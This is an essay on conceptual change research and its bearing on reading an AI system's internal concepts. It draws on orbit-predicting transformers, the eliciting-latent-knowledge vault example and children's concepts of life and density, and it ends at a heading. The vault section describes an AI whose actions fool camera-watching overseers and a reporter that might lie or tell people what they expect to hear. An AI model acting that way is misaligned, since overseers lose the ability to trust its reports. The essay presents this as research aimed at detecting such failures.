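# What conceptual change research says about translating AI concepts into human ones

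## Why an AI system's knowledge may not fit human concepts

Conceptual change is a change in the concepts a person thinks with, rather than in what the person believes. Psychologists have studied it in children, and historians have studied it in scientists. It is relevant to artificial intelligence because an AI system develops its own way of representing the world during training, which may not match the concepts of the people who later ask it questions. When they don't match, it can be hard to find out what the system believes, even if it answers honestly.

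Planetary orbits give a small example. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models, to predict a planet's next position from its earlier ones. Some networks received only the last two positions, and others received the last hundred. The researchers then searched inside the networks for quantities a physicist would recognise. The two-position networks contained the gravitational force on the planet almost exactly, with an R² of about 0.999 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always guessing the average). In the hundred-position networks, the R² for force fell to about 0.9. Those networks instead contained the geometry of the orbit (the axes of the ellipse and a vector that fixes its orientation) almost exactly, with an R² of 0.998.

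Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses in the early seventeenth century, decades before Isaac Newton explained them by a force. The hundred-position network also predicts a planet's path by continuing an ellipse, and it contains only a rough trace of the sun's pull. It still predicts better than the two-position networks do. Someone who wants to know the strength of the pull can easily calculate it here, because in these simulated orbits it depends only on the planet's distance from the sun, but they need Newton's formula to do so.

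In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) came close to testing whether an AI system's knowledge fits a human concept, in this case Newtonian force. Their transformer predicted positions in unfamiliar solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further on examples of the correct forces so that it would output forces as well, but its force predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for the formula that best fitted those predictions, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and in three of the five the force did not depend on distance at all. A comparison model that worked from the true state of each system recovered Newton's law every time.

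These two results are less alike than they look. Vafa and colleagues conclude that their network had learned a patchwork of rules of thumb. Liu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how the network took in coordinates, which left it without an accurate map of space. On either account, the network may have had no settled alternative to the concept of force. The hundred-position networks had a coherent alternative, which belongs to another theory, and only a system with such an alternative offers anything to translate from.

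### Concepts, beliefs and internal representations

A concept is a unit of representation, in a mind or a machine, used to identify things in the world and make inferences about them. Someone with the concept of a diamond can tell diamonds from other stones and infer that a diamond will scratch glass. A belief is something its holder takes to be true, and having one requires concepts. Nobody can believe that the diamond is in the vault without concepts of diamonds, vaults and being inside. An ontology is the whole set of concepts a person or system uses to represent the world. (Philosophers also use the word for the study of what exists.) Two people with the same ontology can disagree about nearly everything and still say exactly what they disagree about.

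Philosophers and psychologists have no settled account of what a concept is. Even so, Gouvêa and Brigandt point out in *Conceptual Change* that historians and philosophers of science have learned a good deal about particular concepts, such as gene, acid and temperature, without committing themselves to any one account.

Each layer of a trained network turns one long list of numbers into another, and an internal representation is a pattern in these lists that varies with some feature of the world. Liu and colleagues found a representation of force with a linear probe. They took many orbits for which they knew the force and looked for the weighted sum of the network's internal numbers that came closest to it. If a weighted sum matches the force well, the network represents force, at least in the sense that a simple calculation can recover it.

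That sense is weak in two respects. First, as Liu and colleagues concede, the person using the probe has to know beforehand what to look for, so probes built from human vocabulary will miss any variable that humans have no word for. Second, the network may not use a quantity that a probe can read. Vafa and colleagues note that when several descriptions of a situation are all readable, a probe cannot show which one the network uses.

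Their own method tests behaviour instead, by teaching the network a new task from a few examples and watching which situations it treats alike. A network that has a given concept should give the same answer for situations the concept groups together, and usually different answers for situations it separates. Networks trained on moves from the board game Othello did poorly on this test, tending to treat different board positions alike when they allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained one of these networks further to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right. It may be more accurate to say that the network has beliefs only about moves, though a human player would want to say that it has a false belief about where the pieces are.

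### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, is the best-known statement of the problem of finding out what an AI system believes. Its example is a vault that guards a diamond and is full of sensors and machinery too complicated for its owners to operate. An AI system runs the machinery. The core of the system is a predictor, which takes a camera's current view and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system searches for actions whose predicted pictures look good to people.

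Some actions lead to pictures that look good because the diamond is safe, while others lead to the same pictures because somebody has put a screen in front of the camera or swapped the diamond for a fake. To predict the pictures correctly after tampering, the predictor must in some way represent the tampering. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is to train the system to report such things when the people questioning it can't check them. A component called the reporter would do this by reading the predictor's internal state and answering questions in human language.

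Christiano and colleagues don't define what it means for the predictor to "know" that the diamond is gone, but they describe signs that together make a strong case that it does. Something in the system's computation reliably correlates with the fact and improves the system's predictions, and the system can also predict how people talk about such facts. These signs work well for a plain theft. They work less well when that part of the computation correlates with the fact in ordinary cases but not in strange ones, because what the system has learned may then not match the human concept.

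"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives an example of a mismatch that is easy to translate. A person might track the diamond with one variable whose values are "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The reporter can then search the points for the diamond and check which of the person's three values covers that location. The paper's concern is that the most accurate model of the world might contain nothing from which "diamond" could be recovered so simply. It suggests that the mismatch probably won't be as tidy as people thinking in solid objects and the machine in atoms. Its greater concern is messy differences that no one could describe as a higher or lower level of the same picture. A reporter trained only on questions that people can check might then learn to say what a person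 would expect to hear.

### Lies, mistakes and answers to another question

Suppose a thief has swapped the diamond for a glass copy, and the reporter answers "yes" when someone asks whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The system may be lying, which would mean that its internal state registers the swap and it understood the question but answered falsely anyway. It may be mistaken because the predictor missed the swap. Or it may have answered a different question from the one the person meant. Perhaps its nearest variable to "diamond" stands for anything that produces a certain glitter on camera, including both the diamond and the glass, in which case "yes" is a correct report.

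Christiano and colleagues count an answer as a failure of a training method when the system understands the question, the answer is unambiguously wrong, and the system knows that it is wrong. A lie meets all three conditions, but a mistaken system does not know that its answer is wrong, and a system that answers a different question has not understood the one the person asked.

The person at the vault hears the same "yes" in every case, but the cases need different remedies. Rewarding honesty won't help if the system already reports its own variable correctly. Better prediction may not help either if the sensor readings are always the same for stone and glass.

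Even a system that knows human language may have knowledge that doesn't fit human concepts. Christiano and colleagues accept the ability to predict human answers to almost any hypothetical question as sufficient for understanding a term. By that standard, a good language model understands "diamond". But predicting what people would say requires a model of people, and we would need experiments to find out whether the system has connected that model to the variables it uses to predict what happens in the vault.

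Sometimes the human concept is itself faulty. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who blame influenza on miasma, or bad air, and who question an AI system that models viruses. If ten guests fell ill after a party, these people might ask whether miasma was present. Christiano and colleagues would like the system to say yes if a virus was responsible, since something real caused the pattern that people use the word to explain, and no if someone had poisoned the guests. They admit that the human idea of miasma is too vague to make either answer unambiguous, and they exclude such cases from their problem. They think unambiguous questions may be enough for safety, because if it is unclear whether people are alive and well, something has already gone wrong. But excluding ambiguous cases leaves out some of those that most resemble conceptual change.

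### A goal about carbon atoms

An older version of this worry was about goals. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that uses classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model of the world, that model may not include atoms, which would leave the goal without a definite meaning.

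De Blanc proposed building a map φ from states of the new model to states of the old one. If U is the function that scores states of the old model, the agent can score a new state by applying φ and then U. The map may send one new state to several old ones with different probabilities. To choose φ, de Blanc looked for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible.

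De Blanc's test case was an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor with four places, then learns that there are five. The procedure matched the ends to the ends and split the middle place about evenly between the two old inner places, which preserved the goal. This result is encouraging, but the case is easy because the agent can tell in either model when it is at an end of the corridor, and that does much to determine the mapping. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies.

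Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online reference work, considers an agent with the seemingly precise goal of making as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei, and the agent's model has carbon atoms as basic objects. If the agent can only consider universes made of basic atoms, it will explain evidence for nuclear physics in some bizarre way. For instance, it might conclude that a huge computer, itself built of atoms, simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent's camera shows. It would then try to make diamonds in the world outside that computer.

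When an agent with a goal about diamonds learns nuclear physics, common sense suggests it should conclude that a carbon atom was a nucleus with six protons all along. Arbital's entry calls this step rebinding and says that nobody had a formula for it. Common sense doesn't settle whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and the agent's old ontology had no way to distinguish the two. Arbital notes that the problem can also arise without new physics, because an agent that merely finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds has already changed the representation its goal was attached to.

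Asking an AI system a question, like giving it a goal, requires linking human concepts to the system's own model of the world. Christiano and colleagues call one part of the eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) problem "ontology identification". In this part, the system's model does correspond to the human one in some way, but the correspondence is hard to find.

### Where humans have done this before

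De Blanc closed by suggesting that researchers find out how people cope when their own picture of the world changes. Conceptual change research has studied this for decades, though for concepts rather than values. It examines learning in which people have to build new ideas out of old ones that get in the way. *A History of Conceptual Change Research* (diSessa, 2014) traces the field to several disciplines. Developmental psychology contributed Jean Piaget's discovery that children think quite differently from adults. The history and philosophy of science contributed Thomas Kuhn's claim that after a scientific revolution the new theory cannot be stated in the terms of the old. Science education researchers contributed evidence by documenting students' "misconceptions" from the mid-1970s, and one early bibliography lists hundreds of studies.

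diSessa gives the example of a ball thrown straight up. A physicist holds that once the ball has left the hand, gravity is the only force acting on it. Many students say that an upward force from the hand also acts on it. In their account, this force gradually fades, balancing gravity at the top of the throw and then becoming weaker than it. It is too simple to call the students mistaken about force in the physicist's sense, because they don't yet have that concept. No single physics term can replace their "force" and make everything they say true. diSessa remarks that their upward "force" is what physicists call momentum, but the ball's momentum is zero at the top of the throw, where the students say the upward force still balances gravity.

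Conceptual change research documents what happens when two people use the same words for different concepts better than any other body of evidence. Researchers can interview students, set them tasks and follow them as they learn, and they can study what past scientists wrote. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) applies such cases to AI. It argues that people and AI systems need to share concepts before their values can be aligned, and gives the example of an Aristotelian and a Newtonian physicist, who both speak of "motion" but could not have a productive conversation about it.

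According to diSessa, though, conceptual change research has no widely accepted and tested theory, and researchers disagree about whether a beginner's ideas form a coherent whole, much like a scientist's theory, or a loose collection of pieces that come to mind in different situations. The same question applies to the orbit networks, since one contained Kepler's ellipses and the other contained five unrelated laws of gravity.

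## Changing a concept versus changing a belief

A person who learns that whales are mammals changes a belief. They already had the concepts of whale and mammal, and "whales are mammals" meant the same thing to them before and after, but they used to think it was false and now think it is true. In a conceptual change, at least one of the concepts itself changes, so the same sentence expresses a different thought afterward. Two people with different concepts may therefore have no sentence that they understand the same way but disagree about.

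You can't tell from the wording of a belief whether someone has changed a concept or only a belief. Many physics students first believe that there is no motion without a force, and later that there is no acceleration without a force. *What changes in conceptual change?* (diSessa and Sherin, 1998) takes this example from the developmental psychologist Susan Carey. The student may have kept the same concept of force and connected it to acceleration instead of motion, or may have acquired a different concept of force.

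Carey (1988), in *Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults*, describes a talk in which she claimed that four- and five-year-olds have different concepts of animal and baby from adults, partly because they typically don't realise that all animals have babies. Barbara Dosher doubted the claim and asked her four-year-old son whether pigeons have baby pigeons. He said yes, and added that dogs, cows and cats have babies too. When she asked about worms, he thought for a long time and answered, "No ...worms have short worms."

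The boy explained that babies are small, helpless versions of bigger creatures and need the bigger ones to look after them. Worms, he said, can do so little that a small one is hardly more limited than a big one. His mother asked whether one could think of short worms as baby worms. He said that one could, but then one might as well think of small rocks as baby rocks.

An adult who heard only the "no" would probably conclude that the boy had a false belief about how worms reproduce. But his answer is roughly true in his sense of "baby". Carey points out that Dosher would not have noticed the difference without the question about worms. Until then, the boy had said only things she would have said herself.

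Carey accepts that the story doesn't prove the boy's concept differs from an adult's. An adult can translate his "baby" fairly well as "small, helpless animal that needs looking after", so he might just be attaching an ordinary concept to the wrong word. Carey's argument depends on the neighbouring concepts. Preschool children explain what animals do by what they want, and they think of bodies as equipment for acting, with legs for walking and eyes for seeing. They don't yet understand reproduction as a problem that every species has to solve. According to Carey, we can tell a different concept from a different belief only by examining the whole group of related concepts and beliefs.

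### Is a car alive or dead?

No adult phrase works as well for the preschooler's "not alive". Carey's daughter Eliza, at about three years and eight months, found it funny that you can see statues even though they aren't alive, because her grandfather was dead and you couldn't see him. Carey explained that chairs are never alive and so can't die. This gave Eliza another puzzle, since you can see chairs too. A little earlier, she had said that her stuffed bear was dead. When Carey asked whether the bear used to be alive, Eliza said no, it was "in between alive and dead".

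On Carey's analysis, Eliza had a single concept covering what is dead, inanimate, unreal or absent. Adults have no use for a category that groups a dead grandfather with a statue and a fairy. Preschoolers asked for examples of things that are not alive mention George Washington, their grandfathers, monsters and pictures, but not tables and chairs, which are real and present.

This analysis changes the interpretation of one of Piaget's best-known findings, which other researchers have replicated hundreds of times. Children under six or seven often say the sun, the wind, cars or bicycles are alive, and they may say buttons are alive because they hold up your trousers. If these children had the adult concept of life, they would be badly wrong about buttons. Carey thinks they are deciding whether the thing is active, real and present, so "yes" is a sensible answer. In *Science Education as Conceptual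 Change*, Carey (2000) therefore classes such beliefs as true beliefs that use different concepts.

In 1940, Russell and Dennis published the first English-language replication of Piaget's study, but they worded the question differently. Piaget's version was whether a car is alive or not alive. Russell and Dennis told children that a cat is alive, but that if it gets run over it is dead, and then asked whether a car is alive or dead. An adult would say that a car is not alive, but should reject the question "alive or dead?" because it presupposes that a car is the kind of thing that can die. The children's answers were indistinguishable from those in the standard interview. Carey's explanation is that preschoolers take "dead" to mean simply "not alive", so the two questions are equivalent to them.

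The matching results are weaker evidence than they seem, because young children may pick one of two options an adult offers even when neither fits. The examples children give of things that are not alive are better evidence, because nobody gives them options to choose from.

If Carey is right, a questioner can't learn from either answer whether the child thinks a car is inanimate. The child isn't lying and may not be mistaken, and nothing in the reply shows that there is a problem with the question. Asking about more objects in the same way would have the same problem. It is more useful to compare two wordings that, for the questioner, differ only in what they presuppose. If the answers stay the same, the person answering may not make the distinction that the presupposition depends on. The questioner's presupposition may also be wrong, as when people who believe in miasma ask whether it made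 the guests ill.

### Kinds of change

Learning a new distinction doesn't always change a concept. Two-year-olds may not tell collies from poodles, and when they learn to, they add finer categories under "dog" while "dog" keeps its old role. This kind of learning, called enrichment, can produce substantial knowledge. *Knowledge Enrichment and Conceptual Change in Folkbiology* (Johnson and Carey, 1998) gives an example suggested by the psychologist Ken Springer. Children who know that babies grow inside their mothers, and assume that nothing else affects them there, can infer that babies get their physical characteristics from their mothers. They learn a principle of inheritance this way without needing a new concept.

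In differentiation, two or more concepts replace one, and in the strong form the old concept has no role afterwards. For example, Galileo separated average velocity from instantaneous velocity. One runner can have a higher average velocity than another over a race and still be slower at a given moment, so a single concept of "faster" gives conflicting answers about which runner is faster. Children similarly divide "not alive" into dead, inanimate, unreal and nonexistent. Researchers have tested differentiation most directly with weight and density, which many children start with as one concept.

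In the opposite change, coalescence, people merge concepts they once took to be different in kind. Aristotle distinguished natural motion, such as a stone's fall, from violent motion, such as the flight of a thrown stone. Galileo treated both simply as motion. Children do something similar with animals and plants. Preschoolers think of animals as things that act and plants as inactive natural things like rocks, and it makes no sense to them to say that a plant eats or has babies. By about ten (later work suggests seven or eight), they have a single concept of living thing.

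diSessa and Sherin describe an experiment in which Carey looked for this concept. She showed six-year-olds pictures of dogs and flowers and told them that both have "golgi", a word that the children didn't know. Somebody with the concept of living thing would probably guess that other living things have golgi as well. The six-year-olds sometimes said that inanimate objects had it too, as Carey had predicted for children who lack the concept.

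Sometimes a simple property turns out to be a relation. Before Newton, people understood weight as a property of an object, like its shape. Newton made it a relation between the object and another body that attracts it. The question "How much does this stone weigh?" is therefore incomplete without the stone's location, though people can usually leave that out on the surface of the Earth.

A concept can also change at its core while still applying to nearly the same things. Carey defines a concept's core features as the ones that explain its other features. The boy who talked about short worms thinks being small and helpless is what makes something a baby. An older child thinks a baby is an animal's offspring, which is small and helpless because it is young. Both would call a puppy a baby, so the difference can go unnoticed for a long time if we only check which examples they accept.

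Michelene Chi, another psychologist, proposed a further kind of change, in which something moves from one basic category of existence to another. Chi and Hausmann, in *Do Radical Discoveries Require Ontological Shifts?*, take entities, processes and mental states as the broadest categories and use a linguistic test to separate them. "The bee is heavy" is false but makes sense, while "The bee is an hour long" doesn't make sense, because only events and processes last an hour. They call sentences of the second kind category mistakes, and denying one doesn't make it true. For example, a thunderstorm is neither broken nor unbroken. To an adult, "Is a car alive or dead?" has the same problem, because neither word applies to a car.

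Chi and Hausmann give the example of heat, which people treat as a substance when they close a window to keep it in. Chi and Hausmann hold that heat is a process, which arises from huge numbers of molecules moving and colliding at random. They think that moving something to another category is easy for people who already have both categories and know they need to make the move. Children who class whales as fish accept the correction as soon as they're told that a whale is a mammal. Students find the move hard for heat, partly because they don't have the category of a process that emerges from many independent parts, and partly because treating heat as a substance works well enough at home. Chi's classification also differs from Carey's. Chi and Hausmann count the whale correction as a shift between categories, but in Carey's terms the child may change only a belief.

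### Knowing the facts without the concepts

Some psychologists doubt that children's biology involves more than enrichment. On this view, which Johnson and Carey call accretionist, a ten-year-old knows far more about living things than a four-year-old but has the same basic concepts. If so, children who know more about animals should also have a better grasp of ideas such as life and death. Johnson and Carey looked for people whose knowledge of animals and grasp of these ideas did not match.

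Johnson and Carey tested ten people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that usually causes mild to moderate intellectual disability but leaves many people with large vocabularies and a good store of facts. The participants' verbal mental age averaged about eleven and a half. The study compared them with a group of typically developing children of about the same mental age and another group with an average mental age of about six and a half. Some tasks tested general knowledge of animals, for instance by asking participants to name as many as they could or to say which things have which bodily properties. Other tasks tested ideas that should require conceptual change, such as what death is and whether an animal's species depends on its origin or its looks.

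The people with Williams syndrome did as well as the older children on general knowledge but only as well as the six-year-olds on the other tasks. Johnson and Carey had matched the two sets of tasks for difficulty in other respects, so the gap is hard to attribute to the format of the questions. But the result doesn't fully refute the accretionists, because Williams syndrome also impairs analytic reasoning. An accretionist could reply that the harder tasks require longer chains of inference from the same concepts. The experiment does show that accumulating facts about animals is different from understanding biology, which is an important finding, though weaker than the one Johnson and Carey wanted.

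They describe a 21-year-old woman with the syndrome who had read several vampire novels and enjoyed them. She could say that a vampire climbs into ladies' bedrooms at night and bites their necks. When the interviewer asked why, she thought for a long time and suggested that vampires must have "an inordinate fondness for necks". She seemed to have no idea that vampires live on blood or that they are neither alive nor dead. She had a good vocabulary and knew correct facts about vampires without having the concept, and the same could be true of a system that learns from text.

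Johnson and Carey expect some cases to fall between enrichment and conceptual change. They expect conceptual change to take years in a child and sometimes centuries in a science.

### Theories or fragments

Researchers disagree about whether a child has a definite concept of life or force that another concept later replaces, as the discussion so far has assumed. Carey holds that young children have intuitive theories, groups of concepts that depend on one another and explain a range of events. The psychologist Stella Vosniadou holds a more cautious version of this view, in which children have a "framework theory", a set of background assumptions that limits which specific ideas they can form. According to diSessa, Vosniadou uses this to explain why children form only a few models of the Earth's shape, such as a sphere or a pancake. A child can swap one model for another fairly easily, but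 the framework takes a long time to change.

diSessa thinks that beginners in physics have hundreds or thousands of small, loosely connected ideas. He calls them p-prims, short for phenomenological primitives. One of them is that more effort brings more result. Another is that things move in the direction in which you push them, which works well for a cup standing on a table and badly for a ball that is already rolling. diSessa argues that it makes no sense to call such an idea true or false in general. People don't hold it as a universal law, and whether it leads them astray depends on the situation that brings it to mind.

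The most striking evidence that students' ideas are coherent comes from *The Changing Meanings of Force*, by Ioannides and Vosniadou. They asked 105 children and adolescents, from kindergarten to high school, 27 questions about simple situations. They found four main meanings of "force" and a few combinations of these, and almost 90% of the participants used a single meaning consistently. diSessa, Gillespie and Esterly (2004), in *Coherence versus fragmentation in the development of the concept of force*, followed the same procedure closely but could not reproduce the result. When they added new situations, even the students who had seemed most consistent began to differ from one another. diSessa and colleagues concluded that students' ideas are not random, but are not simple or strongly systematic either.

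Clark, D'Angelo and Schleigh later applied both groups' scoring methods to students in five countries. diSessa (2017), in *Conceptual Change in a Microcosm*, reports that their results agreed with his group's and not with those of Ioannides and Vosniadou. This makes it less likely that the disagreement comes only from how researchers score the answers. However, Clark et al. (2014), in *Exploring Sources of Variation in Studies of Knowledge Structure Coherence*, note that the amount of consistency varied substantially across the international studies. They found differences by grade and academic major, but not between two Turkish cities.

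Other studies have supported each side. diSessa and colleagues cite work by Michael Ranney, who asked people to predict the path of a pendulum bob that comes loose in mid-swing and the path of a trapeze artist who lets go. The physics is the same, but only 20% of participants gave matching predictions. Among people who said the two situations were fundamentally similar, only 31% of the paths they drew matched. Samarapungavan and Wiers found that about 80% of the children they interviewed about the origin of species used one consistent explanatory framework. Researchers who varied the details of mechanics problems found that predictions changed from problem to problem but explanations were fairly consistent. People may be more coherent when they explain than when they predict, and more coherent about species than about force. Neither side's general claim has much support across all of these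 subjects.

Vosniadou and Skopeliti (2013) accept that students' ideas can be fragmented but explain this differently. In their view, students begin with a coherent naive physics and fragment it by trying to fit scientific information into it. This explanation is plausible for teenagers who have had physics lessons. To test it, researchers would have to follow the same children from before their first lessons.

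### One classroom, three accounts

diSessa's 2017 paper compares his own account with Carey's and Chi's on a single episode of learning. Six early high school students were studying how objects reach the temperature of their surroundings. A cold glass of milk on a kitchen table warms quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Newton's law of cooling describes this as dT/dt = k(Tₐ − T), where T is the temperature of the milk, Tₐ is the temperature of the room and k is a constant. The milk therefore warms at a rate proportional to the remaining difference.

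The students measured the temperature of test tubes in baths of warmer or colder water. At the next lesson, before anyone had taught them Newton's law of cooling, the teacher asked why the temperature change slows down. One student said that liquids like to be in equilibrium, so they "freak out" and work harder to get there when they are far from it, then calm down and drift when they are close. The others laughed but adopted the idea. On their own, they later dropped the talk of freaking out and kept the rule in Newton's law, that the difference in temperature determines how fast the temperature changes.

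diSessa's explanation is that the student combined two p-prims. One is that things out of balance settle back and slow down as they do, and the other is that more effort brings more result. diSessa had catalogued both years earlier in interviews about mechanics. The episode is awkward for the other accounts. Carey's collaborator Marianne Wiser had designed lessons about heat so that students would not borrow from their naive theory, in which hot things act on passive cold ones. Chi had argued that students can't reach the scientific view of heating and cooling from the idea of an agent that produces an effect. These students reached Newton's law by turning the water into an agent.

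diSessa acknowledges that one class can't show how learning usually happens, and he selected this one because it had succeeded. Another class in the same project built an equally stable explanation that was wrong. The successful students also never used a concept of heat distinct from temperature, so we don't know whether they could have separated those two concepts in the same way. The episode is still evidence against the claim that naive ideas are useless for building scientific ones.

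Few studies follow students' thinking while it is changing. For *The Construction of Causal Schemes* (2014), diSessa looked for such studies in a significant number of papers by Vosniadou, Chi, and Carey and her colleagues, and found none. In a recent handbook of conceptual change research, only one of 31 chapters mentioned microgenetic methods, which track learning closely enough to catch each step. Most studies compare people before and after a change. These comparisons can show that a child's concepts of life, death and animal have all changed between the ages of four and ten, but not whether they changed together, as one would expect if they formed a theory, or one at a time.

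diSessa and Sherin have a more basic complaint, which is that researchers rarely define what a concept is. The golgi experiment shows that six-year-olds don't generalise as adults do. It doesn't show that adults have a single mental unit for "living thing", since several unnamed ideas working together might produce the same answers. Even the word "dog" might depend on a set of mental elements that match no English word. The complaint applies equally to a neural network from which a probe can read off "force".

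The dispute affects how to translate what a person or a machine believes. If concepts form a theory, a translator has only a few core concepts to work out, and careful questions about a few situations should reveal how they fit together. Someone who understands what a preschooler means by "alive" already understands much of what the child means by "dead". But because the concepts depend on each other, if nothing in the adult's system corresponds to the child's "alive", a translation of "dead" will fail too.

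Fragments pose nearly the opposite problem, because each one may be easy to put into words, as "more effort brings more result" is. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin argued against Kuhn that whole theories appear untranslatable only to people who assume that their parts are tightly connected. But a translator of fragments also has to learn, one context at a time, which situations bring each fragment to mind. A student's predictions about a pendulum may reveal little about what the same student expects of a trapeze artist. Similarly, each of the five force laws that Vafa and colleagues recovered from their network might be easy to write down, but none would predict what the network does with a sixth sample of solar systems.

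## Weight and density: one concept that becomes two

Adults use "heavier" in two senses. When they say that lead is heavier than wood, they mean that it is denser, since a large log weighs far more than a lead fishing weight. When they say that one suitcase is heavier than another, they mean that it weighs more. Most adults could explain the difference, but a young child may have only one concept that covers both weight and density.

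Carey contrasts strong differentiation, which leaves the old concept with no role, with weaker cases such as learning to tell collies from poodles. Weight and density would be a strong case, because they are different kinds of quantity. Two identical steel blocks together weigh twice as much as one, but have the same density. No single quantity can behave in both ways, so adults have no general concept that covers weight and density the way "dog" covers collies and poodles.

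### Sorting steel from aluminium

The main evidence comes from an experiment that Smith, Carey and Wiser reported in *On differentiation* (1985). They tested 78 children: 18 each at ages three, four and five, 12 aged six or seven, and 12 aged eight or nine. They used "density" to mean only "heavy for its size", and no child had to measure or calculate anything in numbers.

Smith and colleagues began with size and weight, because Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder had claimed that young children merge the two. The children predicted which cubes would fit into a box and which would make a foam rubber bridge collapse. They made only 11 mistakes in 624 predictions about the box. They made more mistakes about the bridge, but were no more likely to be wrong about small heavy cubes and large light ones than about cubes whose size matched their weight. Even three-year-olds apparently had separate concepts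 of size and weight. This result also shows that their method doesn't find a merged concept in every case. Wang, Williamson and Meltzoff (2018) later found in *Preschool physics* that four- and five-year-olds could use weight to produce physical effects, for example with a balance scale.

For density, they used five steel and five aluminium blocks, all wrapped in yellow paper so that the children had to rely on size and felt weight. The children first practised on pairs of equal size, and the experimenter corrected their mistakes. In the test, the two smallest steel blocks weighed 72 and 148 grams and the two largest aluminium blocks 263 and 300 grams, so children who judged these four by weight alone were likely to make mistakes.

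The children did three tasks:

- They sorted the wrapped blocks, one at a time, into a steel "family" and an aluminium "family".
- They held a small steel block and a larger, heavier aluminium block, and said which was steel. They did this forced choice twice.
- They compared pairs of bare cylinders made of wood, aluminium or brass, and said whether one was "made of a heavier kind of stuff".

Smith and colleagues then looked for a pattern in each child's whole set of answers. A child with a weight pattern in the sorting task put everything below a certain weight with the aluminium and everything above it with the steel. A child with a density pattern sorted the blocks correctly, with at most one careless slip. A child with a density/weight pattern got at least one of the four misleading blocks right and at least one wrong, and no single cut-off in weight could explain the result. One such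 child would put the 72-gram steel block with the steel and the 263-gram aluminium block with the aluminium, which requires some allowance for size. The same child would put the 148-gram steel block with the aluminium and the 300-gram aluminium block with the steel.

The table gives the percentage of children at each age who showed a pattern. The last two columns combine all three tasks. They leave out children who judged by weight on all three tasks or whose answers fitted no pattern.

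| Age | Sorting: weight | Sorting: density/weight | Sorting: density | Forced choice: density | Bare cylinders: density | Overall: one merged concept | Overall: separate density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61 | 6 | 11 | 6 | 17 | 50 | 0 |
| 4 | 61 | 33 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 50 | 0 |
| 5 | 28 | 50 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 83 | 0 |
| 6–7 | 0 | 58 | 42 | 33 | 33 | 75 | 25 |
| 8–9 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 33 | 75 | 33 | 67 |

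Half of the five-year-olds had a density/weight pattern in the sorting task, and 15 of the 18 counted as having a merged concept across all three tasks. Fourteen of those 15 took size into account for some of the wrapped blocks but judged the bare cylinders by weight. Some of them made an exception when both cylinders were visibly the same material, and said these were the same kind of stuff.

The groups are small, and the 75% in the bottom row is nine children. Smith and colleagues also conclude more about the youngest children than the table supports. They say that density is totally absent at three and four, but they classified half of the children at those ages as already having the merged concept.

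### Why a child would put the two together

Piaget and Inhelder described early concepts as diffuse wholes, different in kind from adult ones. Smith and colleagues instead follow Thomas Kuhn, who denied that undifferentiated concepts are inherently confused. In their view, the child's concept has two definite components, "heavy" and "heavy for its size", which the child treats as one thing.

Calling something heavy always involves a comparison. A telephone can be heavy for a telephone, and a bag can be heavy for a child but light for an adult. "Heavy for its size" is another such comparison, and a child who makes it has no obvious reason to think it measures something other than weight.

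Adults have a reason to distinguish weight from density, since density belongs to the material and weight belongs to the object. Smith and colleagues argue that five-year-olds don't yet think of materials in the way this requires. In interviews with some of the same children, even four-year-olds knew that a paper cup cut into pieces is still paper, though no longer a cup. But the younger children tended to judge a material by what large pieces of it are like. Three quarters of the four- to six-year-olds thought that a piece of Styrofoam weighs nothing, while three quarters of the eight- and nine-year-olds said that it weighs a tiny bit, often explaining that everything has to weigh something.

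The researchers also showed the children a ball of clay and a lighter ball of playdough of the same size, then repeatedly divided both. Many five- to seven-year-olds said the clay was heavier until the pieces became very small, and then said the two weighed the same. Only half of the eight- and nine-year-olds said the clay would always be heavier. For a child who thinks about materials this way, "steel is heavy" is the same kind of statement as "tables are heavy", and one concept of heaviness is enough for both.

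### Three states that look alike

A wrong answer about density doesn't show that a child has merged it with weight. Some of the children Piaget and Inhelder studied thought that popcorn gets heavier when it pops, because it gets bigger. They might have had one concept for size and weight, or they might equally have had two and believed that bigger things weigh more.

In the same way, a child who says that a heavy block is made of heavier stuff could mean any of three things. The child may have a concept of weight but not of density, and so be answering about weight. The child may have both concepts but believe that heavier objects are always made of denser materials. Or the child may have a single concept that covers both weight and density.

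A child with no concept of density should never allow for size, in any task. About half of the three- and four-year-olds fit this prediction. But the concept can't be absent in a child who puts a 72-gram block with the steel and a 263-gram block with the aluminium, because that child is allowing for size.

The second state, in which the child believes that weight and density go together, is harder to exclude. Smith and colleagues directly tested a similar belief about size and weight. When they told children to pick a steel object that would weigh the same as an aluminium one, many of those under eight picked one of the same size. But when they showed the children a large wax ball and a smaller clay ball and asked whether one was heavier, 78% wanted to lift them before answering. The children seem to have used size as a rough guide to weight when they had nothing better.

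There was no equivalent test for weight and density, but the experiment does offer some indirect evidence. A child who believes that heavy things are made of dense materials might use weight to guess density, but would have no reason to use density to guess weight, since anyone can feel an object's weight by holding it. Yet when the researchers asked which of two cylinders was heavier, some children picked a small dense one over a larger one that weighed more. Eleven children gave answers that suggested density was interfering with their judgments of weight, and eight of them were among the 46 who counted as having a merged concept.

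Eight children out of 46 is not many. Both children and adults also experience a well-known illusion in which the smaller of two equally heavy objects feels heavier. But adults who lifted the same cylinders with their eyes closed didn't find these pairs especially close in weight, so the illusion is probably not the whole explanation.

### How well the data meet the criteria

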